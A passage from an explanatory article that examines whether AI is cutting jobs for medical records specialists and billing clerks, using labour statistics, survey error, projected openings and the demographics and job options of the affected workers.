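The losses elsewhere came mostly from three large occupations. Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, general secretaries 31,030, and one group of sales representatives 28,670. These losses total about 190,000, more than the net loss of roughly 150,000 across all 17 occupations, so the other 14 must have gained jobs overall. AI exposure alone evidently doesn't determine whether an occupation shrinks.

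AI isn't the only possible cause of the losses. Companies have moved customer service abroad for decades. Radio announcers, whose numbers fell 20.8 percent between May 2022 and May 2025, also face competition from streaming. The count compares exposed occupations with the whole economy, not with similar jobs that AI can't do, so it can't separate AI's effect from these pressures.

Job openings may show a change sooner, because an employer can stop hiring long before it lays anyone off. Goldman Sachs economists cited in the story found that openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI is likely to substitute for workers. Openings fell more gradually in other occupations, including those where AI is more likely to assist. Hospital coding could belong to either group, depending on whether a person still reviews the codes. Fewer advertisements for coders would also be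 hard to interpret. A hospital that has struggled for years to fill a coding job might stop advertising it because software can do the work, or because it has given up looking.

### How large a fall the statistics could detect

The government's occupational survey counted 194,720 medical records specialists in May 2025, according to Wagedex's *Medical Records Specialist Salary*, which republishes the data. The employment projections start from a higher number partly because they include self-employed people.

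Like any survey, this one has sampling error. For a similar but broader occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* gives a relative standard error of 1.1 percent. If the error is still about that size, the standard error of the change between two independent counts is

√2 × 1.1 percent = 1.6 percent.

A fall would have to exceed about twice that, or 3 percent (roughly 6,000 jobs), before chance became an unlikely explanation. If all those jobs were at hospitals, the loss would be more than a tenth of the hospital coders counted in the employer survey. The billing cuts with published numbers since 2024, including those at Conifer, total fewer than 1,500 jobs, some of them in other occupations.

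Growth in patient care adds jobs, which can offset part of any loss to AI. The official projection works out to about 0.75 percent more jobs a year, so AI would have to offset that growth before total employment fell. The table shows how long employment would take to fall 3 percent if AI steadily reduced the staff needed for a given amount of work.

| Yearly reduction in staff needed for the same work | Time for total jobs to fall 3% |
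|---|---|
| 1% | 12 years |
| 2% | 2.4 years |
| 5% | 8 to 9 months |
| 10% | 4 months |

The published figures would take years to show the full extent of any job cuts. Each count combines responses collected over three years, and the government published the May 2025 results only in May 2026. If employers cut 9 percent of these jobs in the summer of 2026, the May 2027 count would fall by only about 3 percent, because two-thirds of the responses would date from before the cuts. That count would probably come out in spring 2028, and the full 9 percent drop wouldn't appear until about 2030.

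The census survey is even less precise. Data USA reports a one-year rise of 0.7 percent for 2024, with a margin of error of 7.9 points, so the true change could have been anywhere from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 9 percent.

Longer comparisons, such as one between 2005 and 2025, would also mix any effect of technology with changes in how the Bureau of Labor Statistics produces its occupational estimates. In May 2021, the bureau introduced a new way of calculating them and finished moving to a new classification of jobs.

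Powell forecasts that machines will handle more than 80 percent of coding after 2035. An effect that large would eventually be obvious in these statistics unless other work took up nearly all the time saved. A loss of 1 or 2 percent of jobs a year could remain in doubt for much longer. Monthly payroll records from hospitals and their vendors would show a change sooner, especially if researchers compared the number of coders with the number of patients treated.

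### Who holds the jobs, and where they could go

Women hold 89 percent of medical records jobs, and the average worker is 46, according to Data USA. Women also hold 87 percent of billing clerk jobs, where the average age is 45, according to Data USA's *Billing & posting clerks*. Job losses in hospital billing would therefore fall mainly on mid-career women.

Few of these workers have a bachelor's degree. Among medical records specialists, about 31 percent have some college but no degree, 25 percent have an associate's degree, and 20 percent have only a high school diploma or its equivalent. Employers usually want a postsecondary certificate for medical records jobs, while billing clerks typically learn on the job after high school. Hospital records jobs pay a median of $59,120, compared with $50,980 for all US workers, and do not require a four-year degree.

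Employers could substantially reduce the number of medical records specialists without layoffs by not replacing those who leave. The government projects about 14,000 openings a year in the occupation, about 1,600 of them from growth. The other 12,400, equal to about 6 percent of the workforce, come from people retiring or moving to other occupations. If employers replaced none of them and people kept leaving at the same rate, the number of jobs would fall by 23 percent in four years and by half in about 11. The finance chiefs who told Black Book Research that they expected to replace at least half of their coders by 2030 would therefore also need layoffs or transfers.

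A hospital with many coders near retirement could cut jobs much faster than one with a younger staff. A quarter of medical records specialists are in their fifties.

For coders who have to change jobs, the better-paid jobs in the field require more education. Health information technologists and medical registrars earn a median of $68,020 and typically need an associate's degree, which a quarter of medical records specialists already have. Medical and health services managers earn a median of $123,860 but typically need a bachelor's degree. Neither occupation could easily absorb a large share of displaced coders unless employers added positions or relaxed their requirements.

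Other office jobs that use similar skills are also at risk. The roughly 1.5 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks earn a median of $50,670, close to what medical records specialists earn. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* projects a 6 percent decline in these jobs by 2035, a loss of 85,600. A coder could review claims for a health insurer at about the same pay as at a hospital, but there are fewer than 30,000 such jobs, and insurers are automating too.

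The government projects that health care support occupations, which involve caring for patients, will grow 13.3 percent by 2035, more than any other major group. Medical assistants, who are in this group, earn a median of $45,690. After some training, a billing clerk could become a medical assistant for about the same pay. A typical hospital medical records specialist would take a pay cut of about 23 percent, and someone who codes from home would have to start commuting.
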